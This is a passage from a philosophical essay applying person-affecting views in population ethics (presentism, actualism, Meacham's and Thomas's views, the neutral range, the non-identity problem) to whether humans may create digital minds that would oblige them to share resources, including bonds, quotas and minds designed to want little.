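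A more damaging objection is that the view can forbid creating good lives merely because they could have been better. Meacham discusses a case, suggested by James Patten, in which someone can create nobody, create two people with welfare 5 and 10, or create the same two with welfare 6 and 9. Whichever pair of lives is created, one person has 1 less welfare than they could have had, which the view counts as a harm. Creating nobody harms no one, so it is the only permissible choice, even though both lives would be good and nobody else would be worse off.

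Digital minds would often be in this position, since any that share a fixed supply of computing power could each do better if the others got less. Suppose a laboratory can run two minds with welfare 30 and 10, or with 20 each. Either way, one mind falls 10 short of what it could have had, so the laboratory is not permitted to run both.

Meacham replies that the verdict seems odd only because people assume that a third option can't matter. He compares it with a choice between creating nobody, creating two people with welfare levels of 5 and 10, and creating the same two people at 10 and 20. The third option seems to make the second impermissible, but it is also better for both people, so they would have good reason to complain about the second. In Patten's case, neither way of creating the two people is better for both of them, and in his reply Meacham does not explain why the availability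 of each should make the other wrong.

Another objection is that, on this view, good lives can't make up for bad ones. Suppose that creating ninety minds would leave the humans as they were, but one of the minds would have a welfare of −1. The view then forbids creating any group that includes that mind, however happy the others would be. Critics have argued that similar views require humanity to stop having children. Meacham answers that in realistic cases refusing to have children also leaves some people worse off than they could have been, and that a theory might judge uncertain lives by their expected welfare. He accepts that creation is forbidden in an artificial case without these complications, where a deity can add one blissful person together with one whose life is not quite worth living.

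These objections concern how the view treats new lives. They would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to make digital minds if doing so harmed no humans, but in B the ten humans bear all 600 units of harm.

### Views that count actual people

According to actualists about moral status, only people who do or will actually exist count. This view runs into difficulty here because the choice itself determines whether the digital minds will ever exist. Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, criticizes a strong and a weak version of the view. (The actualism discussed in the case of Professor Procrastinate is a different theory, about later choices.)

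Strong actualists count everyone who will actually exist, given what the choosers will do. Suppose the humans can choose only A or B. If they are going to choose A, only the humans count, and A is better by 1,000 to 400. If they are going to choose B, the minds count as well, and B is better by 4,000 to 1,000. So whichever option they choose turns out to have been required. Hare objects to views on which an act's moral status can depend in this way on whether someone performs it. Strong actualism would also give no guidance to people who were still deciding.

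Weak actualists judge each option by the people who would exist if the humans took it. An option is permissible if no other option would be better for those people. With three options open, the view gives the following results.

- A is impermissible, because the ten humans would have 1,050 in A+ instead of 1,000.
- A+ is impermissible, because the hundred individuals in it would have 4,000 in B instead of 2,850.
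- B is permissible, because the same hundred would have 2,850 in A+, and in A the humans would have 1,000 and the minds nothing.

If A and B are the only options, both are permissible. Each is better than the other for the people in it.

The verdicts on B assume that existing can be better for a digital mind than never existing. Many defenders of person-affecting views deny this, because nothing can be worse for someone who doesn't exist. If they are right, the minds gain nothing in B compared with A, the humans still lose 600, and B becomes impermissible. With three options available, a weak actualist would then have to say that the humans can't avoid acting wrongly. These results could be avoided if, as Rabinowicz (2009) suggests in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, such a comparison holds only when the person exists, because it must be about someone. Existing may then be better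 for a mind in B than never existing, even though never existing would not have been worse for it if nobody had made it.

It is very odd for weak actualism to rule out A because of A+, since the humans in A could have been 5 better off only by making ninety minds and treating them in a way that the view itself forbids. Roberts (2018), in *Modal Ethics*, argues from a case called "Addition Plus" that both forms of actualism are false, because people who never exist can still matter when we evaluate acts that leave them out. That seems right here, because the best defence of choosing A over A+ is that the minds would have been badly treated in A+, and this defence is good even though the minds never exist if the humans choose A.

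Gustafsson (2024) describes a case in which utilitarianism restricted to actual people prescribes choices that are worse for everyone whose interests matter than the opposite choices. The naive presentists get a similar result. By following their view at both steps, they leave every human who counted at the start with 40 instead of 100.

### Hard and soft views

Most of these disagreements matter less to the fourth premise than the distinction between hard and soft views, which Thomas (2019) illustrates with an example in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*. Adam, who stands for the present generation, has a welfare of 10 if nobody else exists. Creating three more people with good lives would reduce his welfare to 9. On a hard view, creating them is wrong because Adam would have a complaint if they were created, and nobody would have a complaint if they were not. On a soft view,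 it is permissible either to create them or not to.

Thornley applies the distinction between hard and soft views to a case much like the running example. Everyone on Earth will live a wonderful life by default. They could instead take on burdens so heavy that their lives would be barely worth living, and create a great many other people with lives no better than that. Hard views forbid this choice, while soft views may permit it but don't require it.

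Soft views may seem inconsistent with neutrality about making happy people. If the new people's good lives are no reason to create them, it is unclear how those lives could excuse harming somebody else. Thomas answers with the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. In Parfit's case of the stranger's arm, the size of the sacrifice justifies doing nothing but does not require it. In the same way, the good lives of digital minds might justify the humans' loss without giving anyone a duty to create the minds. The slogan therefore does not by itself rule out Douglas's suggestion that the value of new lives could outweigh harm to existing people, so a defender of the side-effect objection also needs a hard view.

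Some hard views also require us to create better-off people rather than worse-off ones. Thomas thinks these are probably the most popular type, and sketches one. His example compares two outcomes by adding up the effects on people who exist in both, with further terms for people who exist in only one. Good lives that only increase the population add nothing to the total. In the running example, this view ranks the outcomes in a cycle, so each is worse than another.

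- A+ beats A by 50, the humans' gain.
- B beats A+ by 1,150, the gain to all hundred individuals.
- A beats B by 600, the humans' loss.

Majority votes can also form cycles, and Thomas suggests borrowing a solution from voting theory. One method drops the weakest of the three results, which here is A+'s win over A by 50. That leaves A beating B and B beating A+, so the humans should choose A.

This answer depends on the numbers. If the minds' work raised each human to 165 in A+, then A+ would beat A by 650, A would still beat B by 600, and B would beat A+ by only 550. B's win over A+ would be the weakest of the three, so the humans should choose A+. But once the minds existed, only A+ and B would remain, and B would win. The view would then have the same problem as presentism, and only humans who thought ahead would stay in A.

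Thomas published a group of related views in 2023, some hard and some soft. On a simple soft version, one outcome beats another only if it does less harm and contains more total welfare. Harm is again the amount by which people fall short of what they could have had, but here it is measured only between the two outcomes being compared. An option is permissible if nothing beats it.

| Outcomes compared | Harm | Total welfare | Result |
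|---|---|---|---|
| A and A+ | 50 in A, 0 in A+ | 1,000 in A, 2,850 in A+ | A+ beats A |
| A+ and B | 1,800 in A+, 650 in B | 2,850 in A+, 4,000 in B | B beats A+ |
| A and B | 0 in A, 600 in B | 1,000 in A, 4,000 in B | Neither wins |

With all three options available, only B is permissible, since something beats each of the others. With only A and B available, the humans may choose either. Weak actualism gives the same verdicts, and both views can require terrible sacrifices. Suppose B instead gave each human −100, a life of misery, and each mind 43. Its total would be 2,870, slightly more than that of A+, and it would do slightly less harm compared with A+ (2,050) than A+ would do compared with B (2,070). B would still beat A+, A+ would still beat A, and nothing would beat B. The humans would therefore be required to make the minds and live in misery for their sake.

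A defender could reply that an impermissible option shouldn't make another option impermissible. If A+ therefore doesn't rule out A, the humans may choose either A or B, so they would at least be free to refuse the misery. But a company could still inflict it on them without doing wrong, because the total in B would be higher.

### The neutral range

The theory that emerges from Broome's discussion of neutrality ranks whole outcomes without sorting people into those who count and those who don't, so many would not call it person-affecting. But it is one of the most careful attempts to capture the idea behind Narveson's slogan, and someone attracted to the slogan might well adopt it.

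One view uses a single critical level of welfare, *c*. Adding someone above that level makes the world better, adding someone below it makes the world worse, and adding someone at it leaves the world's value unchanged. The value of an outcome is found by subtracting *c* from each person's welfare and adding up the results.

- A is worth 10 × (100 − *c*), or 1,000 − 10*c*.
- A+ is worth 10 × (105 − *c*) + 90 × (20 − *c*), or 2,850 − 100*c*.
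- B is worth 100 × (40 − *c*), or 4,000 − 100*c*.

B is always worth 1,150 more than A+. B is better than A if *c* is below 33⅓, and worse if *c* is above it.

The intuition of neutrality, however, is that adding a person is neutral at many levels of wellbeing, not just one. As Rabinowicz explains, "neutral" then can't mean that the world stays equally good. A world with an extra person at 50 is better than the same world with that person at 40, so the two can't both be exactly as good as a world without the person. Each must instead be incommensurate with that world, meaning that it is not better, worse or equally good. The levels at which this happens form the neutral range.

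One outcome is then better than another only if it is better at every critical level in the range. B is better than A if the whole range lies below 33⅓, and A is better than B if the whole range lies above it. If the range includes levels on both sides of 33⅓, such as 10 to 50, A and B are incommensurate.

Where the range begins therefore matters. If it begins at 35, a digital mind with a welfare of 20 would have a life worth living, but its existence would make the world worse even if it affected nobody else. Rabinowicz finds this rather implausible and thinks there is strong pressure to start the range at zero. If it starts there, A can never be better than B in the running example, because B scores 4,000 and A scores 1,000 when *c* is zero.

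Broome's main objection to the neutral range is that it makes neutrality "greedy". Moving from A to B combines a bad change, the humans' loss of 600, with a supposedly neutral one, the addition of ninety minds at 40. Together they should be bad. Instead, A and B are incommensurate, so adding the minds keeps the humans' loss from making B worse than A. Rabinowicz shows how large such losses can be with a case in which two people fall from 30 and 40 to 3 each, while a hundred new people are added, also at 3. If the neutral range includes both 1 and 3, this outcome is not worse than leaving the two people as they were.

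Rabinowicz replies that Broome conflates two meanings of "neutral". A change that leaves the value of the world exactly as it was can't cancel anything, but there is no reason to assume the same of a change that only makes the world neither better nor worse. Similarly, in Parfit's example of a poet and a novelist, a slightly worse poet might still be no worse than the novelist. The small loss in quality would be cancelled in the same way as the humans' loss is in B.

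This defends the theory well, but it undermines the side-effect objection, which treats the minds' lives as neutral in the first sense. If Rabinowicz is right, we can be neutral about creating happy minds without concluding that B is worse than A. Broome himself abandons the neutral range for a single critical level whose exact position is vague. That would not support the objection either. If the vagueness extends to both sides of 33⅓, it is indeterminate whether A or B is better.

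The humans would still have to decide what to do, and both philosophers admit that this is difficult. On Rabinowicz's account, two options can be incommensurate because it is permissible to prefer either one. The humans could then choose A without making a mistake, but they could not criticize someone who preferred B on the grounds that B was worse.

### Dependence on options and identities

Several of these views change their verdicts when A+ is available. Mogensen doubts that person-affecting views can be defended by making an outcome's value depend on which options are open. An outcome can come about without anybody choosing it, and then there are no options for its value to depend on. If an extra happy person who came to exist by chance would make the outcome better, it is hard to see why the same person would not do so if somebody created them.

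This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such a view to show that A is the better outcome. A defender of the side-effect objection doesn't have to show that, as we saw with Parfit's paradox, because the question is whether the humans may create the minds. Meacham similarly evaluates acts, and he denies that any ranking of outcomes both stays the same in every situation and determines what people ought to do.

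Person-affecting views also depend on who is identical to whom, which could be a problem for minds that can be copied. Suppose a company shuts down each of its digital minds every night and starts an exact copy in the morning. A presentist has to count the copy's welfare if it is the same individual, but can ignore it if the copy is a new individual, in which case the company never owes its minds anything beyond the present day. Thornley sketches an argument that person-affecting views are false because moral obligations can't depend on questions of identity like this one, which have no answer to discover. Thornley has some sympathy for the argument but does not rely on it.

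The ten humans in A are the same people as the ten in B, and the minds don't yet exist, whatever we conclude about the identity of copies. So the argument doesn't directly affect the verdict about the humans' loss. But it does suggest that a view based entirely on identity is a poor guide to what humans would owe digital minds after creating them, and the side-effect objection needs a view that covers both the loss and those later obligations.

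### The verdicts compared

The table shows what each view permits. For the neutral range, it lists the outcomes that no other outcome beats.

| View | A, A+ and B open | Only A and B open |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | A+ | A |
| Necessitarianism | A+ | A |
| Dasgupta's two stages | A | A |
| Meacham's harm minimization | A | A |
| Thomas's hard view (2019), dropping the weakest result | A | A |
| Weak actualism | B | A or B |
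| Thomas's soft view (2023) | B | A or B |
| Neutral range entirely below 33⅓ | B | B |
| Neutral range on both sides of 33⅓ | A or B | A or B |
| Neutral range entirely above 33⅓ | A | A |

If the humans will share, the right-hand column applies. In that column, five of the first seven views forbid the creation and two permit it, so not all person-affecting views forbid it. The fourth premise holds only for hard views, on which the good lives of new minds can't justify a loss to people who exist anyway.

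Removing A+ makes four of the views less favourable to creation. Presentists and necessitarians go from favouring creation to forbidding it, while weak actualists and Thomas's soft view go from requiring it to only allowing it. If a company asked about all three options, presentists would permit it to build the minds, and weak actualists would require it to build them and share everything. In both cases the company would be exploiting the fact that A+ seems available, though the humans can reach it only by refusing the minds what they owe them.

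The choice between hard and soft views is more difficult. Hard views are too strict about small losses. If creating ninety minds with a welfare of 1,000 each would lower each human's welfare by one unit, a hard view would forbid it, and many people who like Narveson's slogan would hesitate to accept this. A defender could say that the humans are free to accept so small a loss, but this defense fails if one of them refuses.

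Soft views have the opposite problem if they add up the minds' gains. With ninety minds, Thomas's soft view permits reducing each human from 100 to 40 as long as each mind has at least 7, because the total is then slightly above 1,000. With enough minds, it would permit this even if their lives were barely worth living. A more cautious soft view might compare individuals one at a time. Each human loses 60 in the move from A to B, while each mind has a life worth only 40, so the minds' lives might not be good enough to justify the loss.

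But comparing gains and losses one at a time could also undermine the duty to share. In the move from A+ to B, each human loses 65 and each mind gains only 20, so someone using this method would need another reason to require the transfer, such as priority for the worse off. That priority could support sharing once the minds exist without supporting their creation, since a mind that is never created is not badly off.

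## Future generations, other creators and the reach of a prohibition

Suppose a hard view is correct, so the ten humans' loss makes it wrong to create the minds. In the running example, those humans are already alive when somebody decides to create the minds. A real project might impose its largest losses much later, on people not yet conceived when the decision is made. Whether the prohibition protects those people depends on whether they would have existed without the project.

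### Depletion

Parfit imagines a community deciding whether to deplete or conserve certain resources. If it depletes them, people will live slightly better for the next three centuries. For many centuries after that, people will live much less well than they would have after conservation, though their lives will still be worth living. The community seems to have a strong reason to conserve the resources. Parfit argues that depletion would not be worse for any of the people who live later, which rules out the obvious explanation of that reason.

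Which people exist depends on when their parents conceive. Under the two policies, people would take different jobs, meet different partners and have children at different times, and a child conceived two months later would be a different child. Even small events can change who is born. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit mentions a miners' strike in 1974 that made British television close down an hour early, which changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. Such effects spread until, after a few centuries, nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. People in the depleted world can't say that conservation would have been better for them, because under that policy they would never have lived. Parfit calls this the non-identity problem.

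A large project to create digital minds would surely change who is born at least as much as an hour less television did. Shulman and Bostrom therefore suggest that there would presumably be no person-affecting duty to avoid creating super-beneficiaries if the humans who lost out belonged to a later generation whose identities depended on whether the super-beneficiaries were created. There would be no such duty to create them either, because person-affecting views are neutral about making happy people.

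### The same project on two dates

Suppose a company's project will eventually oblige ten humans to share their resources with ninety digital minds. Those humans will have 40 units of resources each, whereas without the project ten humans would have had 100 each. The transfers are due in either 10 years or 200 years, and nobody alive today will live another 200 years. If they are due in 200 years, the humans alive today make a small profit from the project and never have to share.

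| Transfers fall due in | Humans alive now | Humans alive when the transfers fall due |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 40 with the project, 100 without it | The same ten people |
| 200 years | 105 with the project, 100 without it | Ten people at 40 with the project, ten different people at 100 without it |

In the first version, each of the ten humans loses 60, and a hard view forbids the project. In the second, the project is worse for nobody, because the humans alive now gain 5 each and the later humans have lives worth living that they could not have had otherwise. Presentism, necessitarianism and Dasgupta's two-stage view all forbid the first version and favour the second, although ten humans end up with 40 in both versions.

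The prohibition weakens gradually between these dates. If everyone lived to exactly 80 and the birth rate were steady, half of the humans alive in 40 years would be people alive today, and after 80 years none would be. But if medicine allowed people to live for several centuries, today's humans would have to share their resources after all, and a hard view would forbid the 200-year project too.

Whether an act is worse for someone does not depend on how long its effects are delayed. Parfit describes a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills or injures thousands of people. The same people would have been born if he had checked the tank, so his laziness is worse for them. Suppose instead that a community adopts a risky energy policy, which causes a similar disaster two centuries later. The victims would never have existed under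 a safer policy.

Digital minds could raise the same problem. Suppose an engineer seals a computer in a vault and sets it to create the ninety minds in 200 years. If the computer affects nobody's life until then, the humans who have to share would have existed anyway, and the engineer has harmed them. A company that did the same after a worldwide advertising campaign would harm nobody, because the campaign would have changed who was born, and the humans who have to share would not otherwise have existed. But it is hard to believe that advertising the project could make it permissible.

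Some hard views avoid this problem. Meacham's view pairs the later humans in one outcome with those in the other, so it counts the ten who have 40 as falling 60 short of the ten who would have had 100, and it forbids both versions. Hard views like Thomas's, which require people to create better-off people instead of worse-off ones, might also forbid both. Someone who wants the prohibition to protect future generations needs a view of this kind, which does not rest only on what is better or worse for particular people.

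### Abandoning the narrow restriction

Parfit thinks the non-identity problem makes no moral difference, and supports this with a choice between two medical programmes. In one, doctors test pregnant women for a condition that would disable the children they are carrying, and treat those who have it. In the other, doctors test women before they conceive, and tell those with a similar condition to wait two months until it has passed. Each programme would result in 1,000 healthy children a year instead of 1,000 disabled ones, but there is money for only one. Cancelling the first would be worse for particular children, who could have been cured, while cancelling the second would be worse for nobody, because the healthy children would have been different children. Parfit still judges the two programmes equally worthwhile.

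Parfit concludes that we must abandon the narrow restriction, on which welfare matters only when an act is better or worse for particular people. In his reply to Boonin-Vail, he adds that the restriction fails just as clearly for the rightness of acts as for the goodness of outcomes. So a defender of the side-effect objection can't avoid the problem by objecting only to the act of creating the minds, because depletion also seems to be a wrong act even though it is worse for nobody. Shulman and Bostrom similarly point out that, on a strict person-affecting view, people now have no moral reason to limit the effects of climate change on future generations. Most people would reject a view that implies this.

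But depletion shows only that there are reasons besides losses to existing people, and those losses may still matter. A defender could keep the objection and add Parfit's principle that, if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This principle doesn't require anyone to create extra people, so the defender could remain neutral about making happy people. However, it doesn't cover the 200-year project, which results in ten later humans and ninety minds rather than just ten later humans. Parfit thought the principle needed support from a wider theory that also covered cases with different numbers of people.

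Another way to repair the restriction is to change the definition of harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a threshold account, on which an act can harm people by bringing them into existence below a certain level of welfare. If the threshold is 50, the 200-year project harms the ten later humans, who have 40. But it also harms the ninety minds, who also have 40, so humans would no longer be the only ones with a complaint. If the threshold is 30, the project harms nobody, and neither does the 10-year version, in which each human falls from 100 to 40. The entry also discusses a combined account, on which people are harmed if they are either below the threshold or worse off than they would have been. With a threshold of 30, the 10-year project then harms people but the 200-year one doesn't, so the original puzzle returns.

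### Counting existence as a benefit

In his draft *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) tries to solve the non-identity problem by widening the person-affecting idea. He argues that being caused to exist can be good for someone, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. On his Wide Principle, an outcome is in one way worse than another if its people benefit less than the other outcome's people would have. Depletion is objectionable because conservation would have benefited other people more. Similarly, the later humans' low welfare counts against the 200-year project, but the minds' good lives count in its favour.

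How much they count depends on the version of the principle. In 1984, Parfit distinguished a version that adds up the benefits from one that averages them. Creating the minds is better under the total version, because B has the higher total, but worse under the average version, because A has the higher average.

He also considered measuring the benefits of each choice relative to the other. Moving from A to B takes 60 from each of ten humans and gives 40 to each of ninety minds, a net benefit of 3,000, or 30 per individual. Staying in A benefits each human by 60, or 600 in all. The total version again favours B, and the average version favours A. But if each mind had 80 in B, the net benefit would be 6,600, or 66 per individual, so even the average version would favour creation, although each human would still lose 60. Parfit thought this way of measuring benefits inferior because it often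 leads to contradictions.

In the 2017 paper, Parfit combines the two ideas. One outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. He thinks the second matters more but gives no exact weights, and even finds it hard to compare a population at 100 with one twice as large at 75. The principle therefore doesn't clearly settle whether B is better than A, since B has four times the total welfare but gives each individual only two-fifths as much. If everyone in B instead had 95, each human would lose only 5 and the total would rise from 1,000 to 9,500. Parfit would presumably then think B better, though a hard view would still forbid creating the minds.

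### Partial priority

Someone who thinks B is the better outcome might still put existing people first when deciding what to do. Parfit imagines that Jack is 70 and about to die. We can either give him one more year of life or cause someone who will live to 80 to be born instead of someone who will live to 60. Parfit thinks the second choice would have the better outcome, but finds it fairly plausible that we ought to save Jack. He compares this to saving your own child instead of several strangers. But he warns that if every generation put itself first, together they might wreck the Earth.

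McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, gives another reason to discount the benefit of being caused to exist. Suppose we could add twenty years to the life of someone who will exist anyway, but instead arrange for a longer-lived person to be born in place of a shorter-lived one. The person we failed to help could think bitterly that helping them would have been worse for nobody, whereas nobody could have had that thought if we had helped them. Likewise, the ten humans in B can regret that somebody created the minds, but if the humans stay in A, there are no minds to regret not being created.

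McMahan also sees problems with giving the benefit of existence no weight. We would then have no reason to create someone who will live to 80 instead of someone else who will live to 60. And if the bad things in a new life counted but the good things did not, it would generally be bad to have children.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that more people might accept a view that gives existing people extra weight but not absolute priority. In the running example, moving from A to B means the humans lose 600 and the new minds get lives worth 3,600. The humans' loss would outweigh the minds' benefits only if each unit of loss counted more than six times as much as a unit of benefit. With 9,000 minds at 40 each, it would have to count more than 600 times as much. Because people can copy digital minds cheaply, any fixed weight could eventually be too small to protect humans. A defender could instead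 limit the loss anyone may impose on an existing person, however much new minds would benefit.

### Uncertainty about population ethics

People who are unsure which view is correct could multiply the value of an act on each theory by the probability that the theory is true, then add up the results. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that as more lives are at stake, this method increasingly favours the choices that maximize total welfare, or total welfare above a critical level, even if the theories that recommend those choices are unlikely to be true.

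Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that a hard view is correct and a 10% chance that only total welfare matters. On the hard view, B is 600 worse than A, while on the total view it is 3,000 better. The expected value of creating the minds is −540 + 300, or −240. If there were 900 minds with a welfare of 40 each, B would be 35,400 better on the total view, and the expected value would be −540 + 3,540, or 3,000. To maximize expected value, you would then have to create the minds even though you think doing so is probably wrong.

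This calculation assumes that a unit of value on one theory is worth the same as a unit on the other, which is hard to justify. Shulman and Bostrom note that some ways of handling the uncertainty might lead people to conclude that all resources should go to creating super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that people should set aside at least some resources for existing humans. That would allow super-beneficiaries to be created but limit what humans lose.

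### When somebody else makes the minds

Suppose a company secretly creates the ninety minds, and the ten humans find out afterwards. The humans are now in A+ and can't return to A, so hard views no longer give them a reason to refuse to share. The company's wrongdoing doesn't weaken the minds' claims either. If a government forbade couples to have more than two children, it would still have to let third children go to school. The humans' complaint is against the company, and they may be able to make it compensate them.

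The humans may have no one to complain about, even though they have to share their resources. If an earlier generation started the 200-year project, the later humans owe their existence to that decision, so on a narrow person-affecting view the earlier generation did nothing wrong.

A prohibition based on net harm may also fail if there are several possible creators. Suppose two companies are each ready to make the same ninety minds if the other doesn't. Whichever company goes ahead can say that the humans would have ended up in B anyway, so its act left nobody worse off. Yet if neither company made the minds, every human would have 60 more. To condemn the creation, a hard view would have to judge what the companies do together.

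Once the first minds are created, they count as existing people, so the prohibition protects them too. If somebody adds another ninety minds that produce nothing, equal sharing reduces everyone in B from 40 to about 21, and the first ninety minds have the same complaint as the humans. But new minds might also benefit the earlier ones at the humans' expense. If they raised the welfare of each of the first ninety minds by 10 and lowered each human's by 30, existing individuals would gain 600 overall. A presentist who adds up welfare would then favour creating the new minds, but would have protected the humans a day before the first minds existed.

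So even if a hard view blocks the first step of the two-step argument, the second step can still apply. Humans who refuse to create digital minds may still have to accept B if somebody else creates them. The prohibition can keep these humans in A only if everyone able to create digital minds obeys it.

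## Whether the costs could be kept from existing humans

So far we have assumed that creating digital minds obliges existing humans to share with them. This is the first premise of the side-effect objection. People who want to create digital minds might try to make it false by requiring the makers to bear the whole cost, designing minds that need or ask for very little, or creating minds on condition that they receive less than humans do.

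### Who should pay for new people

Philosophers have argued about who should pay for children. Elford (2023), in *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice*, quotes Eric Rakowski's remark that "babies are not brought by storks". Rakowski thinks that because particular people decide to have children, it is unjust to make everyone else accept less than a fair share of resources. Paula Casal and Andrew Williams likewise hold that a child's resources should ideally come only from its parents' share.

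Olsaretti's *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children* illustrates this view, known as Parental Provision, with two people who have 30 units of resources each. If one of them has a child and everyone shares the cost, all three end up with 20. Under Parental Provision, the childless person keeps 30, the child gets 30 and the parent has nothing left.

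Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, considers a case that could easily be about digital minds, in which somebody clones millions of people whose lives are barely worth living. The clones have the same claim to equality as anyone else, so meeting their claims would impoverish everybody. Vallentyne finds it grossly implausible that anyone may do this, and concludes that people must cover the "equality costs" of those they create.

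Opponents often point out that children benefit everyone, since they will one day pay for everyone's pensions. In *Children as Public Goods?*, Olsaretti (2013) sees some merit in the argument that non-parents should therefore help with the costs, but prefers a "socialised goods" argument, which is roughly that if a society arranges for everyone to share the benefits of children, it should share the costs too.

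Olsaretti (2017), in *Children as negative externalities?*, considers the claim that it is unfair for non-parents to bear a net cost. One reply is that most of what people count as their fair share depends on other people having had children. Non-parents who complain about a large new generation usually mean that it benefits them less than a smaller one would. They would have a better complaint if they were worse off than if nobody had had children, but they rarely are.

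This reply is much weaker when the new people are digital minds. What the ten humans have in A doesn't depend on digital minds, so a fall to 40 is a loss and not just a smaller benefit. Humans who accept the small gain from the minds' work should perhaps help with the costs, but accepting it hardly commits them to losing 60.

*What Do We Owe to Poor Families?* (2014) suggests another reason to help parents. They may be doing their part in a duty that falls on their whole generation. If so, other people owe them support even if the child leaves everyone else worse off. But someone who accepts Narveson's slogan can't think that anybody has a duty to make digital minds for the minds' own sake.

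Olsaretti also objects that Parental Provision leaves citizens with no duty to give someone a fair share unless that person's parents fail to provide it. This should worry humans too, because if humans owed nothing to minds that other people had made, a rich population of digital minds would owe nothing to poor humans.

Elford distinguishes two reasons for making people bear the costs of their choices. One is that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no choice of their own. The other is that people have a claim against others imposing certain costs on them. The first reason doesn't help the ten humans, because nobody in B is worse off than anybody else. They need the second, and Elford argues that a commitment to equality does not support it. A person-affecting view might support it, because on that view the humans' fall from 100 to 40 matters however much anyone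 else has.

### Bonds and quotas

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. This would soon bankrupt any welfare system, so societies would probably restrict it, perhaps by rationing permits or by requiring prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such rules would be acceptable for humans, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds. John Stuart Mill offers a precedent for the bond. Olsaretti quotes him as saying that a state may forbid couples to marry unless they can show that they can afford to support a family.

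In the running example, a bond would protect humans mainly by discouraging creation. If we treat welfare as money, raising the ninety minds from 20 to 40 costs 650, or about 7.2 per mind. Their work brings the humans 50, or about 0.56 per mind. A company that had to deposit 7.2 for each mind, and could earn at most 0.56 from it, would make none unless it was willing to lose money. In effect, a bond applies the break-even condition to each maker instead of to humanity as a whole.

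The size of the bond also depends on how long the minds will live. Olsaretti distinguishes the cost of raising a child from the cost of adding a new member of society, who will have claims as an adult. For a digital mind, the first cost might be tiny, since a copy of a mature mind is mature from the start, but the second could be enormous because the mind might run indefinitely.

Suppose each mind is entitled to $10,000 a year and the bond earns 5% interest. If the entitlement never rises, a bond of $200,000 will pay it forever. If it rises by 3% a year, the bond has to be $500,000. If it rises by 5% or more, no bond is large enough.

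A quota is simpler because it limits the number of minds directly. In the earlier example of minds added in batches, a quota of ten would have been best for the humans. People would still have a duty to the minds a quota allows, but that duty would stay small enough for them to meet.

Even with a bond or a quota, a society would still have to decide who should have political power. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies, so that a person and their nine copies would each have a tenth of a vote. This seems fair if the copies remember deciding to make copies. It is harder to justify for a new mind, which would lose political power because of somebody else's choice. They nevertheless think that a society might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to remove the incentive to make them.

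### When the creator cannot pay

A company might underestimate what its minds will need, hide some of them, or go bankrupt. Olsaretti explains that defenders of Parental Provision can accept that other people must step in when parents can't pay. This is unjust to those people, but abandoning the child would be a greater injustice. So the creators' liability doesn't make the first premise false. Existing humans would pay only if the creator failed to, but they could still lose as much as they would without that liability.

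The creator might also become destitute, like the parent who gives all 30 units to the child. Hillel Steiner and Vallentyne, whom Olsaretti quotes, deny that such a parent can demand a new equal share, because people are entitled to one only at the start. Most of us would still think that somebody should keep the parent from starving, and then people who created no one would have to give up some of their resources.

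If the creators do bear the costs, the losses fall on existing humans who chose them and so normally have no complaint. On a hard view that simply adds up losses, such as Meacham's, their losses would still count, but such a view could reasonably exempt losses that people knowingly accept.

However, consent covers only what the creators understood. Elford discusses Olsaretti's case of a motorcyclist who crashes through reckless riding. The rider is responsible for the crash, but we can't infer from this whether passers-by may leave the rider to die or should provide treatment and charge for it. Similarly, people who agree to run a digital mind have not necessarily agreed to support it for a thousand years. People who create minds by accident haven't agreed to anything, and Caviola and Saad's respondents expected such accidents to happen often.

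### Minds that want little

Makers could limit what humans would owe digital minds by designing minds that are very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom's example is a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, this mind could live extremely well on almost no resources and would gain nothing from a human's money. Humans would then have no duty of beneficence to give it any.

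They might not have a duty of equality either. Elford describes the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's test, under which people have equal resources if nobody would prefer anyone else's bundle to their own. A mind that cares only about stars would not prefer a human's house and savings to what it has.

This depends on a particular theory of welfare. If pleasure, knowledge and friendship are good for a mind whether or not it wants them, a contented mind could still gain from having more. Dworkin's test also seems suspect when one side has chosen the other's preferences. But if a mind with grander wishes would have been a different individual, giving this one modest wishes deprives nobody of anything, and it is hard to see whom the designer has wronged.

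This design therefore comes closest to making creation harmless, but it would not suit every purpose. Someone who wants a companion with human ambitions, or a simulation of their own brain, has to make a mind whose wishes take many resources to satisfy.

### Minds that give up their claims

A mind might instead be willing to go without an equal share even though it could benefit from one. Shulman and Bostrom consider designing minds that would support special rights and privileges for existing humans. They point out that many people think it acceptable to protect minorities who are expensive to support, including the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

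They recognize that many people would object to engineering human children in this way, but see two differences. Programmers may have no neutral default, since any way of building a mind gives it some preferences. An engineered child might also have deeper wishes that conflict with the engineered ones, whereas designers might be able to make a digital mind whose respect for human interests fits with the rest of its character.

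The main difficulty is consent. People can usually give up what others owe them, but their agreement counts partly because they could have refused. If the maker of a digital mind also chose its willingness to agree, the maker has in effect consented for both sides.

Bostrom and Shulman accept that informed consent does not reliably protect AIs, particularly when somebody has engineered that consent. They also warn that one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. But they don't think it is generally wrong to give an AI particular motivations. That seems right, since it would not obviously be wrong for parents to make their children kinder if they could. Choosing an AI's motivations is much more troubling when the designer profits from them, as humans would here.

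Even the minds' genuine consent to go without might not free humans from having to share. A waiver can release humans from a debt, but in the running example sharing would still help the minds much more than it hurt the humans, which is a reason to share. Similarly, if a friend in pain tells you not to bother fetching the medicine, you still have a reason to fetch it.

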